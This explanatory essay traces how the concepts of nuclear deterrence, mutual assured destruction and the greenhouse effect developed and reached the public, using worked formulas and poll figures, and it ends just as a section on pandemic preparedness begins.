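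Brodie seems to have had the whole idea of deterrence as it applied to a direct attack on the United States, including the punishment, the attacker's calculation, the importance of belief and the need to protect the weapons. He had not worked out how to make a threat believable on behalf of an ally when carrying it out would mean the destruction of one's own cities. That problem became urgent only when the Soviet Union acquired its own bombs, so events delayed its solution more than vocabulary did.

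Criminal law was a poor guide to deterrence between nuclear powers, because a court can punish a burglar without risking destruction or being deterred by him. By 1954, a study for the National Security Council, the president's committee on security policy, already included a forecast of "mutual deterrence", in which each side would be afraid to start a general war.

### Why a smaller threat can work better than a huge one

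As a candidate's adviser in the 1952 election, Dulles came close to putting the logic of deterrence into a formula. American Foreign Relations, an online reference work, quotes his promise to make it probable that aggressors would "lose in punishment more than they can gain by aggression". In symbols, a threat deters an attack when

*p* × *C* > *G*

Here *p* is the probability of punishment as the attacker sees it, *C* is the cost of that punishment to the attacker, and *G* is what the attacker expects to gain. Suppose that seizing a city is worth 10 units to the attacker. The other numbers in this table are also invented:

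| Threat | Cost if carried out | Probability in the attacker's mind | Expected cost | Result when the gain is 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-out nuclear retaliation | 1,000 | 0.5% | 5 | attack |
| All-out retaliation with twice the destruction | 2,000 | 0.25% | 5 | attack |
| Defence with troops and tanks | 40 | 60% | 24 | no attack |

Defending with troops works even though it threatens only one twenty-fifth of the damage. Doubling the nuclear threat achieves nothing if it also makes the threat half as believable. Beccaria gave similar advice, but he thought the certainty of a punishment mattered more than its severity, whereas in the formula doubling either has the same effect.

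But the table also shows that the nuclear threat can deter an attacker who thinks it is unlikely to be carried out. Dividing the gain by the loss gives the probability at which the attacker is deterred, which is 1 per cent for all-out retaliation and 25 per cent for the troops. Kaufmann's criticism of Dulles therefore depends on the Soviet leaders putting the chance of all-out retaliation below about 1 per cent, and nobody could measure so small a probability in another government's thinking. Brodie's point about "a good chance" supports the large threat here.

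A threat to use the same weapon can also be believable in one place and not in another. RAND's history distinguishes basic deterrence, which protects the threatener's own territory, from extended deterrence, which protects allies. If Soviet leaders thought an attack on American cities would bring retaliation nine times out of ten, their expected loss would be 900 in the units above. The probability of retaliation for an attack on West Berlin would be far lower, because by retaliating the United States would invite an attack on its own cities.

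Thomas Schelling, an economist who worked on nuclear strategy, suggested that even if a government cannot convincingly threaten to choose a general war, it can threaten to start events that might get out of control. In July 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, he sent President Kennedy a memorandum on the subject. According to *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, an essay on Schelling's ideas, he advised that if nuclear weapons were used, their purpose should be to send a message about risk, and destroying the target would be "incidental". Nitze saw that if the Americans used three weapons, the Soviets might use six and the Americans twelve, until one side decided to launch everything first.

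The formula also leaves out what happens to a country that does nothing. If its leaders expect an attack anyway, waiting is dangerous too, and a threat may push them into striking first. Schelling therefore insisted that deterrence needs reassurance, a believable promise not to punish a country that stays at peace. Psychology experiments have also found that people tend to take greater risks to avoid a loss than to make a gain, so a government that thinks it is losing may attack even when, by the formula, it should not.

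### Weapons that survive the first blow

The cost *C* depends on the weapons a country would have left after an attack, which may be far fewer than it has in peacetime. Albert Wohlstetter, a RAND strategist, built a famous argument on this point in *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1958), about a year after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. The journal Foreign Affairs published a version in January 1959. Wohlstetter rejected the common assumption that two countries with hydrogen bombs would automatically deter each other, because a force has to overcome several obstacles before it can retaliate. It must be affordable year after year in peacetime, survive the attack, receive the order to retaliate, reach enemy territory, get through the defences and destroy its targets despite any shelters.

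Losses at each stage compound. If a surprise attack destroys 90 per cent of 500 bombers crowded onto a few airfields, 50 remain. Perhaps 80 per cent of those receive the order to retaliate, 75 per cent of those that receive it reach enemy territory, and half of those get past the defences, so 15 reach their targets. A country with 100 missiles hidden in submarines might do much better. If 90 per cent survive, 80 per cent of the survivors receive the order and 90 per cent of those work, about 65 reach their targets.

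Strategists call this surviving force a second-strike capability. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Another Look at the Importance of Overseas Bases*, Wohlstetter defines it as "the ability to strike back even after a well coordinated surprise attack", and adds that it is neither automatic nor easy to achieve. The definition made the idea partly testable, because engineers could calculate how many aircraft would survive on a given airfield, though not what Soviet leaders would think of the result.

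The United States spent heavily on such protection. It kept bombers in the air within reach of their targets, waiting for a signal to go on, and in 1960 it began sending missiles to sea in submarines. From 3 February 1961 to 24 July 1990, according to American Foreign Relations, a plane equipped to take command of the nuclear forces was always in the air. Some of these precautions looked threatening to the Soviet Union, whose government protested in April 1958 about American bombers flying towards its territory. Strategists call it a security dilemma when measures that make one country feel safer make another feel less safe.

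People also disagreed about how large a force deterrence required. Supporters of "minimum deterrence" thought that a small, well-protected force would be enough. *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, an article in the air force's unofficial magazine, Air & Space Forces Magazine, quoted Wohlstetter in support of a much larger one. It argued that deterrent strength must be "overwhelming" because the country could count only on what it would have left after an attack.

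### "Stability", a metaphor from economics

By the late 1950s strategists were asking whether deterrence was "stable". Wilson argues that "stable", too, came from outside strategy. Schelling had trained in the 1940s as a Keynesian economist, in a school that studied how some people's spending becomes other people's income. In 1958 he applied the same kind of model to the fear of surprise attack.

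A stripped-down version has two countries that each have a 2 per cent chance of attacking for reasons of their own. Each then adds a fraction *k* of the chance that it thinks the other will attack. If the countries are alike, the chance *a* settles where

*a* = 0.02 + *k* × *a*, so that *a* = 0.02 / (1 − *k*)

When *k* is 0.5, the chance of an attack settles at 4 per cent. When *k* is 0.9, each side's fear increases the other's until the chance reaches 20 per cent. When *k* is 1 or more, the chance keeps rising until somebody attacks. Keynesian economists use the same algebra to calculate how much an extra dollar of spending raises a country's income. Second-strike forces lower *k*, because a frightened country that can retaliate after an attack has less reason to strike first.

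The stability metaphor is useful because it explains clearly why protecting weapons might reduce the danger for both sides, but not everyone meant the same thing by "stability." In 1956 the physicist C. W. Sherwin described a "truly stable state" as one in which a country's own cities and weapons are safe while its enemy's are vulnerable. For Schelling's followers, stability required both sides to be vulnerable. According to *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, strategists never settled on a single definition.

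In 1956, two years before Schelling's paper, Wohlstetter and two colleagues wrote a report about protecting American bombers. In an interview for the Harvard Gazette's *Cold War arms-control pioneers perhaps weren't peacemakers we thought they were* (2025), Wilson said that strategists often used stability to justify policies they already preferred for other reasons. The dates support the claim that the theory came after the policy, but they do not show that the policy was wrong, since people often find the best argument for a precaution after they have taken it.

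### How a critic named "mutual assured destruction"

In the 1960s the secretary of defence, Robert McNamara, needed a limit on the number of nuclear weapons. He had first favoured attacking Soviet forces and sparing cities, but the air force then asked for about 10,000 Minuteman missiles. McNamara's staff chose a different standard, which they called "assured destruction". Even after a surprise attack, the United States should be able to destroy 20 to 25 per cent of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry. Bombers, land-based missiles and submarines would each need enough warheads to deliver the equivalent of 400 megatons.

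These numbers had little analysis behind them. Kaufmann, who was advising McNamara at the time, admitted in 1996 that he thought of assured destruction as "a white lie", used mainly to "fend off the Air Force". Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In the Shadow of MAD* (2001) gives his account along with that of General Russell Dougherty, who had commanded the bombers and missiles. Dougherty insisted that "we never targeted cities", although strikes on military targets would have killed tens of millions of people.

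Donald Brennan of the Hudson Institute, a research organisation, disliked the policy. In the New York Times in 1969, he added "mutual" to McNamara's phrase "assured destruction", producing the acronym MAD. He wanted the United States and the Soviet Union to look for a way to stop holding each other's people hostage. His name for the policy lasted, and opponents of nuclear weapons and supporters of missile defence both used it, for nearly opposite purposes.

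The joke also shifted the phrase's meaning somewhat. "Mutual assured destruction" can mean a situation in which each side can destroy the other, or a policy of keeping it that way. The situation existed by the 1970s, but the phrase was misleading as a description of American plans because it implied that the only plan was to destroy Soviet society. From 1974 the government developed smaller attack options against military targets, and President Carter approved a further version of this approach in July 1980.

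### What Russian and Chinese speakers meant

RAND's history defines deterrence both as changing an enemy's estimate of costs and benefits and as "the generation of fear". English uses one noun for both ideas, but Russian has two: *sderzhivanie*, from a verb for holding something back, and *ustrashenie*, which means intimidation. Soviet writers often used *ustrashenie* for the American policy and *sderzhivanie* for their own, so the choice of noun could make a policy sound aggressive or defensive. *Sderzhivanie* was also the usual Russian translation of "containment", the American policy of limiting Soviet influence.

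The difference went beyond translation. Boylan, Brennan and Kahn (1972), in *An Analysis of "Assured Destruction"*, a research paper for the Pentagon, found nothing like assured destruction in published Soviet works on strategy. Soviet writers promised a devastating response to an attack but did not argue that a country should leave its own cities vulnerable. The Soviets treated the American decision to build a missile defence for cities as prudent, although McNamara's theory implied that they should have felt threatened.

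Boylan and his co-authors were not neutral, since one of them, Brennan, had coined the term MAD. Two months after they finished, the Soviet Union signed a treaty that strictly limited missile defences. Its leaders may have accepted the American idea, feared that the Americans would build better defences, or wanted to save money. The two governments could therefore agree on a limit without necessarily sharing a theory.

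Russian official usage has since become broader. The 2015 national security strategy lists political, diplomatic, economic and informational measures, as well as military ones, under "strategic deterrence". An American reader who takes the phrase to mean nuclear threats would miss most of what it covers.

The usual Chinese word for deterrence is *weishe*, which joins a character for power with one for frightening people into submission. Schelling distinguished deterrence, which stops someone from acting, from making someone act, for which he coined the word "compellence". *Weishe* can cover both. *The Science of Military Strategy*, from China's Academy of Military Science, gives it the functions of dissuading opponents from doing something and persuading them to do something. When an American official says that the United States is strengthening deterrence, the official may mean to reassure,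 while a Chinese listener hears a plan to bully.

Whether a threat works also depends on whether the other side is afraid. Boylan and colleagues quote an unnamed Chinese official who said that if a country does not fear nuclear weapons, they "are not a deterrent". He assumed that the United States would almost certainly not use them. His reasoning fits the formula above quite well, with the probability close to zero, so on this point the two countries shared the concept but disagreed about the numbers.

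In 2008, after nearly two decades of meetings, the US National Academies and a group of Chinese arms control scientists published an English–Chinese glossary of about a thousand nuclear security terms. Glossaries like this are most useful for physical things, such as a type of warhead, because both sides can point to the same object. For "deterrence", a glossary can give interpreters a word to use and note that it may have a wider meaning, but it can't show what a government intends to do with its weapons, which was often what the other side wanted to know.

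### Can anyone test it?

Courts punish people every day, so criminologists can compare crime rates before and after a change in the law, but no government has ever carried out a threat of nuclear retaliation. The historian Francis Gavin, in *Beyond Deterrence*, calls deterrence a "nonoccurrence", something that would have happened but did not, so nobody can observe it.

How strongly eighty years without a war between the great powers suggests that nuclear weapons worked depends on how likely such a war would have been without them, which nobody knows. If the chance had been 1 per cent a year, eighty peaceful years would have happened about 45 per cent of the time anyway, so they would be weak evidence that the weapons worked. If the chance had been 5 per cent a year, eighty peaceful years would have happened less than 2 per cent of the time, and the evidence would be strong.

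Apparent failures are not decisive either. North Korea attacked South Korea in June 1950, when the United States had far more atomic bombs than the Soviet Union. Critics can count this as a failure of deterrence, but supporters can reply that the threat was unclear, because Secretary of State Dean Acheson had appeared to leave South Korea outside American interests in a speech that January. RAND's history gives the second explanation, which may well be right. But no event can count against the theory if peace is taken as evidence that the threats were credible and war as evidence that they were not.

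Wilson told the Harvard Gazette that the scientists who promoted stability had ties to weapons contractors and military institutions, and that they always argued for more research to make better weapons. They also dismissed disarmament as "destabilizing", arguing that the first country to rearm would have a huge advantage. In *Strange Stability*, an essay named after Wilson's book, Matias (2026) concludes that people who define such words can steer policy, and suspects that "safety" and "alignment" might have a similar effect in debates about AI.

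A financial interest does not make an argument false, and rearmament is a real difficulty for disarmament. The charge is more convincing when it is about how flexible the words were. The same concept of a secure second strike supported both a small force and an "overwhelming" one, which suggests that it did not settle how large the force should be, the question that mattered most to the people paying for the weapons.

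Gavin notes that great powers have largely stopped fighting wars of conquest, which was deterrence theory's main prediction. Trade, changing norms and the cost of conventional war could also explain this, but he finds it hard to imagine that nuclear deterrence did not play the central part. He finds the theory much less convincing as an account of American policy. The United States bought far more weapons than a secure second strike required and worked hard to stop other countries from acquiring nuclear weapons, even though the theory suggested that more nuclear states might mean fewer wars.

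That record weakens the claim that the word "deterrence" locked governments into a doctrine, because they departed from the doctrine when they wanted to. It also weakens the claim that the strategists' ideas kept the peace. A closely related idea, compellence, did get a practical trial in the 1960s, when an official who was a friend of Schelling's planned the bombing of North Vietnam in gradual steps to make its government stop supporting the insurgency in the South. North Vietnam continued its support, but most strategists think compellence is harder than deterrence.

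## Why did the "greenhouse effect" take so long to reach the public?

Physicists could test the basis of the greenhouse effect in a laboratory by 1859, but the idea remained obscure. The English physicist John Henry Poynting introduced the term in 1907, and in 1981 only 38 per cent of American adults told pollsters that they had heard or read about it.

### Why a greenhouse is a poor model

Sunlight passes fairly easily through the air and warms the ground, which gives off infrared radiation. Water vapour, carbon dioxide and a few other gases absorb most of this radiation and send it out again, upwards and downwards, so most of the heat escapes to space only from high in the atmosphere. The planet is in balance when the layer where heat escapes is just warm enough to radiate as much energy as the planet absorbs from the sun. *New Evidence of an Enhanced Greenhouse Effect* (2011) gives a simplified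 account in which this layer is at 254 K (−19 °C) and about 6.5 kilometres up. The ground averages 288 K (15 °C), so the air cools by about 5 °C per kilometre of height. Adding carbon dioxide pushes the escape layer higher. If it rises by 200 metres, heat escapes from air about 1 °C colder, which radiates less. The planet then gains heat until the new layer has warmed to 254 K, by which time the ground is about 1 °C warmer too.

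A greenhouse stays warm because its glass stops warm air from escaping, whereas the atmosphere slows the loss of radiation, as Easterbrook (2015) explains in *Who first coined the term Greenhouse Effect*. In 1981 the NASA scientist James Hansen and his colleagues suggested comparing the atmosphere to a leaky bucket instead. If water runs in at a steady rate and the holes get smaller, the level rises until the outflow matches the inflow again. The bucket is closer to the physics, but the greenhouse was already the standard comparison.

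The term "greenhouse effect" also describes a natural process without which the ground would average about −18 °C. The danger comes from strengthening that process. By 1988 the term's meaning had shifted, and most Americans who recognised it took it to mean the threat of warming.

### Eighty years among specialists

The French mathematician Joseph Fourier suggested in the 1820s that the atmosphere slows the planet's loss of heat, but he didn't know how and never used the term. IPCC (2007), a report by the United Nations panel that assesses climate science, credits the Irish physicist John Tyndall with identifying which gases absorb heat radiation. Tyndall thought that changes in these gases could account for the climate changes that geologists had found. The Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius was also trying to explain the ice ages when he published the first detailed calculation in 1896. He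 found that each doubling of carbon dioxide adds roughly the same amount of warming:

Δ*T* = *S* × log₂(*C* / *C*₀)

Here *C*₀ and *C* are the amounts of carbon dioxide before and after the change, and *S* is the warming from one doubling. Arrhenius put *S* at 5 to 6 °C, and the usual central estimate today is 3 °C. With that value, the increase from about 280 parts per million before industrialisation to about 425 in 2025 would eventually cause about 1.8 °C of warming.

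Arrhenius compared the atmosphere to a "hothouse", and his colleague Nils Ekholm compared it to the glass of a "green-house" in 1901. Ekholm also explained that heat escapes from a high layer of the atmosphere, which many later accounts left out. Poynting then used the term "greenhouse effect", which he preferred to "blanketing effect", in an article criticising another scientist's estimates of planetary temperatures. He kept the phrase in quotation marks, a sign that it was new. In 1909 the American physicist R. W. Wood objected that real greenhouses do not work by trapping infrared radiation. Easterbrook thinks Wood took the comparison too literally, but the argument helped establish the name.

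According to Weart (1997), a historian of physics, the American geologist Thomas Chamberlin reinforced Arrhenius's work over the next few years, but nobody else took it up. Those who did think about warming were not alarmed. As Weart (2018) shows in *The Public and Climate*, Arrhenius expected the warming to take thousands of years and to bring better harvests. Ekholm hoped people would learn to regulate the climate. The English engineer Guy Callendar argued in 1938 that warming from fossil fuels had already begun, but he welcomed it as protection against another ice age, and nearly every climate expert rejected his argument.

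For half a century, specialists used the term for a process they considered harmless, remote or unproven. The public had noticed warmer winters, and in 1939 Time reported that old men who remembered harder ones were right, but few people connected the weather with carbon dioxide. In Weart's account, deadly smog, attempts to make rain by seeding clouds, and nuclear weapons helped make a human effect on the climate believable in the 1950s.

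Official warnings came before public interest. In 1965 President Johnson's science advisers wrote that rising carbon dioxide might measurably change the climate by 2000. In 1971 an international group of scientists published a longer study, *Inadvertent Climate Modification*. They still could not be sure whether the climate would warm or cool, because industrial smoke and dust cool the planet while carbon dioxide warms it. In 1979 a National Academy of Sciences panel under the meteorologist Jule Charney found "no reason to doubt that climate changes will result" if carbon dioxide kept rising. It estimated that doubling carbon dioxide would cause 1.5 to 4.5 °C of warming.

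### Two bursts of news that changed little

Pollsters began asking about the greenhouse effect around this time. Their wording varied, and the last question below uses a different term.

| Date | What Americans told pollsters they had heard of | Share |
|---|---|---|
| May 1981 | "greenhouse effect" (heard or read about it) | 38% |
| 1986 | "greenhouse effect" (heard or read about it) | 39% |
| September 1988 | "greenhouse effect" (heard or read about it) | 58% |
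| late 1989 | "greenhouse effect" (heard of it) | 79% |
| 2006 | "global warming" as an environmental problem | 91% |

Recognition of the term "greenhouse effect" hardly moved between 1981 and 1986, since the change from 38 to 39 per cent is well within the error of a normal poll. This is surprising, because those years included the first two bursts of national news about the greenhouse effect. *The Public and Climate Change Since 1980* (2025), an American Institute of Physics essay by Weart, describes both. In the early 1990s, recognition was steady at around 80 per cent.

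Hansen sent an article to Walter Sullivan, the New York Times science writer, a few days before it appeared in Science. On 22 August 1981 Sullivan's story put the greenhouse effect on the newspaper's front page for the first time, with a warning of "almost unprecedented" warming. An editorial a week later called the effect too uncertain to justify a complete change of energy policy.

In October 1983 the Environmental Protection Agency warned that greenhouse warming could be catastrophic and that people would feel its effects within a few years. Days later a National Academy of Sciences panel published a much calmer report, which Sullivan summarised as "the greenhouse effect is for real but we can live with it". Reagan administration officials used the second report to call the first alarmist. The quarrel made a good story and reached national television, but by 1984 coverage was falling,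 and fear of nuclear war, including the new idea of "nuclear winter", took its place. Both bursts of coverage were about reports and predictions, and readers could see no sign of the danger themselves.

### The summer of 1988

Hansen told a congressional committee in November 1987 that major greenhouse changes were certain. Reporters paid little attention, and newspapers focused on a severe winter storm. Hansen suggested to Senator Timothy Wirth's staff that a hearing in hot weather might get more attention, and they arranged one for 23 June 1988. By then much of the United States was in drought, and the temperature in Washington set a record that day.

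Hansen told the senators that he was 99 per cent confident that a long-term warming trend was under way, and that he strongly suspected the greenhouse effect was the cause. Some reporters wrote that he was nearly certain it had caused the drought, which he had not claimed. Several respected scientists rebuked him publicly, though the American Institute of Physics attributes this more to his combative tone and the press reaction than to what he said. Observed warming over the next three decades was quite close to the prediction he considered most likely.

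Up to 1987, each major American newspaper published about two articles a year on global climate change. In 1988, each published about twenty. That year, scientists meeting in Toronto in late June called for cuts in emissions, members of Congress introduced 32 bills on climate, and governments set up the IPCC.

The two hearings are close to a natural experiment, because Hansen gave a similar message at both but only the one held during a drought made headlines. The weather, far more than new evidence, made that hearing a trigger event. But that summer was not the only cause of the rise in public awareness. Weart estimates that about half the public already knew of the problem when the summer began, so much of the rise from 39 per cent would have come before Hansen testified that summer. Alarm over the ozone hole, found in 1985, had already prepared people to believe that industry could damage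 the atmosphere. In Germany, where the American drought played no part, the word *Klimakatastrophe* ("climate catastrophe") spread after a group of physicists used it in 1986. Recognition also rose another 21 points between September 1988 and late 1989, after the heat had ended.

The term took 81 years to reach a majority of Americans, counting from Poynting's article. That figure exaggerates how slowly the public learned of a danger, because for most of those years specialists did not agree that there was one. The lag was 23 years from the 1965 warning and nine years from the Charney report.

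### One problem, several names

Hansen used "greenhouse effect" and "global warming" in the same sentence of his testimony, and "global warming" soon became the usual popular term. "Greenhouse effect" had taken eight decades to become familiar, but it was going out of use within two more. In *Climate Change in Four News Magazines*, Tillinghast and McCann (2013) found that all four magazines had dropped it by 2009.

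According to historian Erik Conway's *What's in a Name?* (JPL, 2008), scientists of the early 1970s preferred the term "inadvertent climate modification". It was clumsy but accurate while nobody knew whether warming or cooling would dominate. The Charney panel dropped it in 1979, using "global warming" for the rise in surface temperature and "climate change" for all the effects of more carbon dioxide, such as shifts in rainfall. Scientific journals still observe that distinction.

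Conway credits the geochemist Wallace Broecker with the first use of "global warming", in the title of a 1975 article. Jokimäki (2015), in *Was Broecker really the first to use the term Global Warming?*, found it in a 1961 paper by the meteorologist J. Murray Mitchell, but Mitchell was describing a past "global warming trend", not a danger. By 1969 another author had used the term in its modern sense, writing that carbon dioxide increases the greenhouse effect and "causes global warming". Such searches are prone to dating errors. Jokimäki found a Google Books result dated 1869 that evidently came from a modern text, and one of the "1970" examples in Jokimäki's own list is an article from 1991.

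Scientists were using "climate change" decades before the 2000s, which rules out one of two popular stories that blame politics for the later move to that term. In that story, scientists abandoned "global warming" in the 2000s because temperatures had stopped rising. Mason (2014), in *Climate Change*, collected scientific papers that used "climate change" or "climatic change" from the mid-1950s onwards. The journal *Climatic Change* began publication in 1977, and the "CC" in IPCC dates from 1988.

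The Republican pollster Frank Luntz tried to promote the term "climate change" but did not coin it, although *Calling it the 'climate crisis' doesn't spur more action* (Young, 2025) repeats the story that he invented it in 2002. In a memorandum to Republicans, Luntz wrote that "climate change" was "less frightening" than "global warming", and that one member of a focus group had compared it to travelling from Pittsburgh to Fort Lauderdale. President George W. Bush often used "global warming" in his speeches in 2001, but according to CorpWatch's *Memo Exposes Bush's New Greenwash Strategy*, the phrase almost disappeared from them in 2002. CNN (2019) describes the same change but adds that not everyone who switched terms had political motives.

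Luntz probably influenced the White House, but his effect on everybody else is much harder to find. "Climate change" had already overtaken "global warming" in books by the mid-1990s. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why are they calling it 'climate change' now?* dates the shift in news coverage to after 2000, so the memorandum may have contributed there, but reporters were also reading more IPCC reports. The public showed no obvious response. *Talking about Climate Change and Global Warming* shows that people searched Google for "global warming" more often than "climate change" from 2004 to 2014, although the gap had narrowed.

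Luntz was right about the tone, since the same study found that tweets about "global warming" were more negative than those about "climate change". But his advice may have backfired. Sightline's *Should I Say 'Climate Change' or 'Global Warming?'* (2011) reports that researchers had found Republicans far more willing to say that "climate change" was happening than that "global warming" was.

Irish Environment's *What's the deal with terms like "greenhouse effect"* dates the sudden spread of the later, stronger terms "climate crisis" and "climate emergency" in the media to late 2018. It finds that experts were using similar language, but ordinary people rarely searched for it online.

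### Hearing the term and knowing what it meant

In a Canadian survey from the early 1980s, 14 per cent of people blamed climate change on space exploration, 12 per cent on pollution and 10 per cent on nuclear tests. Nuclear tests were a reasonable guess for people who had lived through the fallout scare.

More news did not remove such ideas. Around the end of 1989, the anthropologist Willett Kempton and an assistant interviewed 12 people in New Jersey, after two trial interviews. Kempton reports in *American Lay Conceptions of Global Warming* that ten of the 12 had heard of the greenhouse effect, close to the national figure. Most of them fitted it into something they already knew. Some thought it was part of the damage to the ozone layer, and others treated it as ordinary air pollution. Several had learned at school that trees make oxygen and feared that cutting down forests would leave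 people unable to breathe.

One man, whom Kempton calls John, had heard nothing about the subject beforehand. The interviewers gave him a short talk, mentioning the greenhouse effect about eight times and ozone once, to say they would not be discussing it. When they asked him about cars that did not cause the greenhouse effect, he replied that fuel companies had already changed petrol to "cut down the ozone effect".

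Kempton's fourteen interviews could not give national percentages, so he relied on a larger survey for those. The interviews help explain how a misunderstanding affects what a person thinks should be done. Someone who thinks of carbon dioxide as smoke will suggest better filters, which do not remove it. Someone who thinks of ozone will avoid spray cans, even though American manufacturers had mostly stopped using the harmful ingredient a decade earlier. The forecast warming of 3 to 9 °F also sounded mild to people used to much larger swings between winter and summer, although the last ice age was only about 9 °F colder than today on average. Few interviewees connected the problem with energy use, but they easily understood the connection once the interviewers explained it.

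Public recognition of the greenhouse effect did not make it a priority. Kasperson's *Climate Change, The Media, and Public Awareness* describes a poll from the winter of 1987–88 in which a third of Americans called it very serious, yet it ranked 24th of 28 environmental hazards. By 1990 most people had a name for the danger but not a usable concept of it, because they could not recognise its signs, judge its size or say what would reduce it. Even in 2010, only 57 per cent of respondents to a survey reported in NewEnergyNews' *Today's Study What Public Doesn't Know* knew that the greenhouse effect refers to gases that trap heat, and only 45 per cent knew that carbon dioxide traps heat.

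### What organised opposition did to the concept

Once the greenhouse effect became a public issue, companies that sold or burned fossil fuels had a strong reason to resist, since the obvious remedy was to regulate them. In 1989 large oil, car and other companies formed the Global Climate Coalition, which spent tens of millions of dollars over the next decade. The George C. Marshall Institute, a conservative research organisation, published reports that blamed recent warming on the sun and wrongly predicted that the planet would cool as solar activity declined.

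The campaign attacked the parts of the concept that might lead to action and did not dispute the word itself. Some critics argued that the warming was an error in the temperature records, and others that it had natural causes. Sherwood Idso, a scientist who had written in 1974 about the effects of a global warming trend, argued in the 1980s that more carbon dioxide would be good for crops. After the IPCC concluded in 1995 that human activity was probably part of the cause, opponents accused Ben Santer, one of the report's main authors, of dishonesty. BP took another approach in the 2000s by promoting the "carbon footprint", a measure that encouraged people to think about their own emissions instead of the company's.

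Weart's essay for the American Institute of Physics sides with the climate scientists, but the best evidence that the campaign worked comes from other people's counts of newspaper articles. Until 1994, major American newspapers cited respected climate scientists considerably more often than critics associated with conservative think tanks. After 1995 they cited the two groups about equally, although the scientific case had grown stronger. In 2001, 60 per cent of Democrats and 49 per cent of Republicans told Gallup that the effects of global warming had already begun. In 2010 the figures were 70 and 42 per cent, widening the gap from 11 points to 28.

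The industry was responsible for only part of that gap. The Democrat Al Gore had become the best-known politician on the subject, and after the Soviet Union collapsed, some conservatives came to see environmental regulation as the next threat to free markets. Recognition of the term kept rising throughout, and people on both sides knew it but disagreed about whether it described a danger.

The arguments have since changed. Researchers who studied about 12,000 YouTube videos found that in 2018 about two-thirds of the arguments were that warming was not happening or that people did not cause it. By 2023, about two-thirds were that the harm would be small or the remedies would not work.

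### A limit, a budget and a target

In 1992 governments signed a United Nations climate convention that committed them to preventing "dangerous" interference with the climate, but did not agree on how much warming was dangerous. The economist William Nordhaus had suggested in the 1970s that a rise of more than about 2 °C would take the planet outside the range of the past several hundred thousand years. European Union ministers adopted 2 °C as a limit in 1996. The Copenhagen Accord recognised it in 2009, and the UN climate conference at Cancún made it a formal goal in 2010. In the Paris Agreement of 2015 governments promised to keep warming "well below" 2 °C and, mainly at the urging of small island states, to try for 1.5 °C. The 2 °C limit is a political choice based on rough scientific judgement, not an exact physical threshold, but it gave governments a common number against which to compare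 their plans.

The carbon budget turned the limit into a quantity of fuel. In 2009 two groups of scientists showed in Nature that warming depends mainly on the total amount of carbon dioxide people have ever emitted, and hardly at all on when they emitted it. Every 1,000 billion tonnes adds about 0.45 °C, so the amount still available is

remaining budget = 1,000 billion tonnes × (*L* − *W* − *N*) / 0.45

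where *L* is the limit in degrees, *W* is the warming so far, and *N* is the further warming expected from other gases. The writer Bill McKibben carried the idea to a wide audience in 2012 by pointing out that companies already owned far more coal, oil and gas than the 2 °C budget allowed anyone to burn. Students then pressed their universities to sell their shares in those companies. The IPCC published a global budget in 2013, and governments at the Dubai climate conference in 2023 expressed concern that the budget was small and shrinking quickly. In British law "carbon budget" has had another meaning since 2008, a cap on the country's emissions over five years, so two people can use the phrase and mean very different amounts.

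Net zero follows from the same arithmetic. If warming depends on the running total of carbon dioxide, it continues until people remove as much as they emit. The Paris Agreement calls for a "balance" between emissions and removals in the second half of the century, and Britain's 2019 target requires net emissions in 2050 to be at least 100 per cent below their 1990 level. Neither uses the phrase "net zero", but it appeared in the decision of the Glasgow climate conference in 2021.

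The 1.5 °C limit has higher legal standing than ever and is close to being broken. In July 2025 the International Court of Justice advised that 1.5 °C is the primary temperature goal under the Paris Agreement. The World Meteorological Organization put 2024 at about 1.55 °C above the late nineteenth century, the first calendar year past that mark, although the limit refers to an average over decades. In November 2025 the Global Carbon Project estimated that about 170 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide could still be emitted for an even chance of staying below 1.5 °C, or four years of emissions at the current rate. For 2 °C, the remaining amount was about 25 years of emissions. The UN Environment Programme calculated the same month that existing policies would lead to about 2.8 °C of warming this century.

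Net zero has become the most disputed of these terms, perhaps because it sets a deadline and costs money. In October 2025 Britain's Conservative Party, whose government had passed the 2050 target, promised to repeal the law that contains it. In January 2026 the United States left the Paris Agreement and announced that it would also leave the 1992 convention.

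## How did "pandemic preparedness" become policy before Covid-19?

"Pandemic preparedness", like "deterrence", names a way of dealing with a danger rather than the danger itself. *The Legacy of the Pandemic Preparedness Regime* (Bourrier and Deml, 2022) quotes the definition that the United Nations and its health agency, the World Health Organization (WHO), use. It covers the ability of governments, organisations, communities and individuals to anticipate, detect, respond to and recover from health emergencies.

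### Planning without a probability

A government deciding how much to spend against a danger can start by estimating the expected harm:

expected harm per year = *p* × *L*

Here *p* is the chance of the event in a given year and *L* is the number of deaths if it happens. Suppose a pandemic would kill a million people. If the chance is 1 in 20, the expected harm is 50,000 deaths a year, but if it is 1 in 2,000, the expected harm is 500. The same spending can look like a bargain under the higher estimate and wasteful under the lower one, and for an event that has never happened there may be no way to narrow the range.

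In *Unprepared*, an interview with Gilman (2020) that shares its title with his 2017 book, the sociologist Andrew Lakoff described two approaches to threats, precaution and preparedness. People who favour precaution try to prevent an event, as European opponents of genetically modified crops did. Officials who favour preparedness assume that they may be unable to stop it. They suppose that it has already begun, work through a scenario, and note what they lack, such as vaccine, hospital beds or the legal power to impose a quarantine. Then they try to fill the gaps with stockpiles, exercises and alert levels.

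People who disagree about the odds can still agree on a list of gaps, which is the method's great practical advantage. But the list doesn't show how much to spend, because a worse scenario always reveals more gaps. *Crisis! How emergency preparedness logic changes global health policy*, a 2018 essay on Lakoff's book, points out that no country can be completely prepared, and that planners can prepare only for what they can imagine.

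### From civil defence to the swine flu campaign of 1976

Lakoff traces preparedness to the civil defence planners of the 1950s, who planned how to cope with a nuclear attack and its fallout. Officials later used the same methods for earthquakes, floods and hurricanes. They mainly wanted to keep what Lakoff calls "vital systems" running, such as transport, electricity and government. Public health officials, by contrast, had traditionally counted cases of common diseases and looked for ways to reduce them across the population.

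The American response to swine flu in 1976 belonged mostly to the public health tradition. An influenza virus resembling the one blamed for the 1918 pandemic killed a soldier at Fort Dix in New Jersey, and in March President Ford announced a campaign to vaccinate the whole country. More than 40 million people were vaccinated before officials stopped the campaign in December, after some recipients developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, which can cause paralysis. The pandemic never came. In a 1978 study for the government, Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg criticised officials for treating the decision to make the vaccine and the decision to inject it as one. Officials could have stockpiled the vaccine and waited to see whether people needed it.

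### "Emerging diseases" and biological weapons

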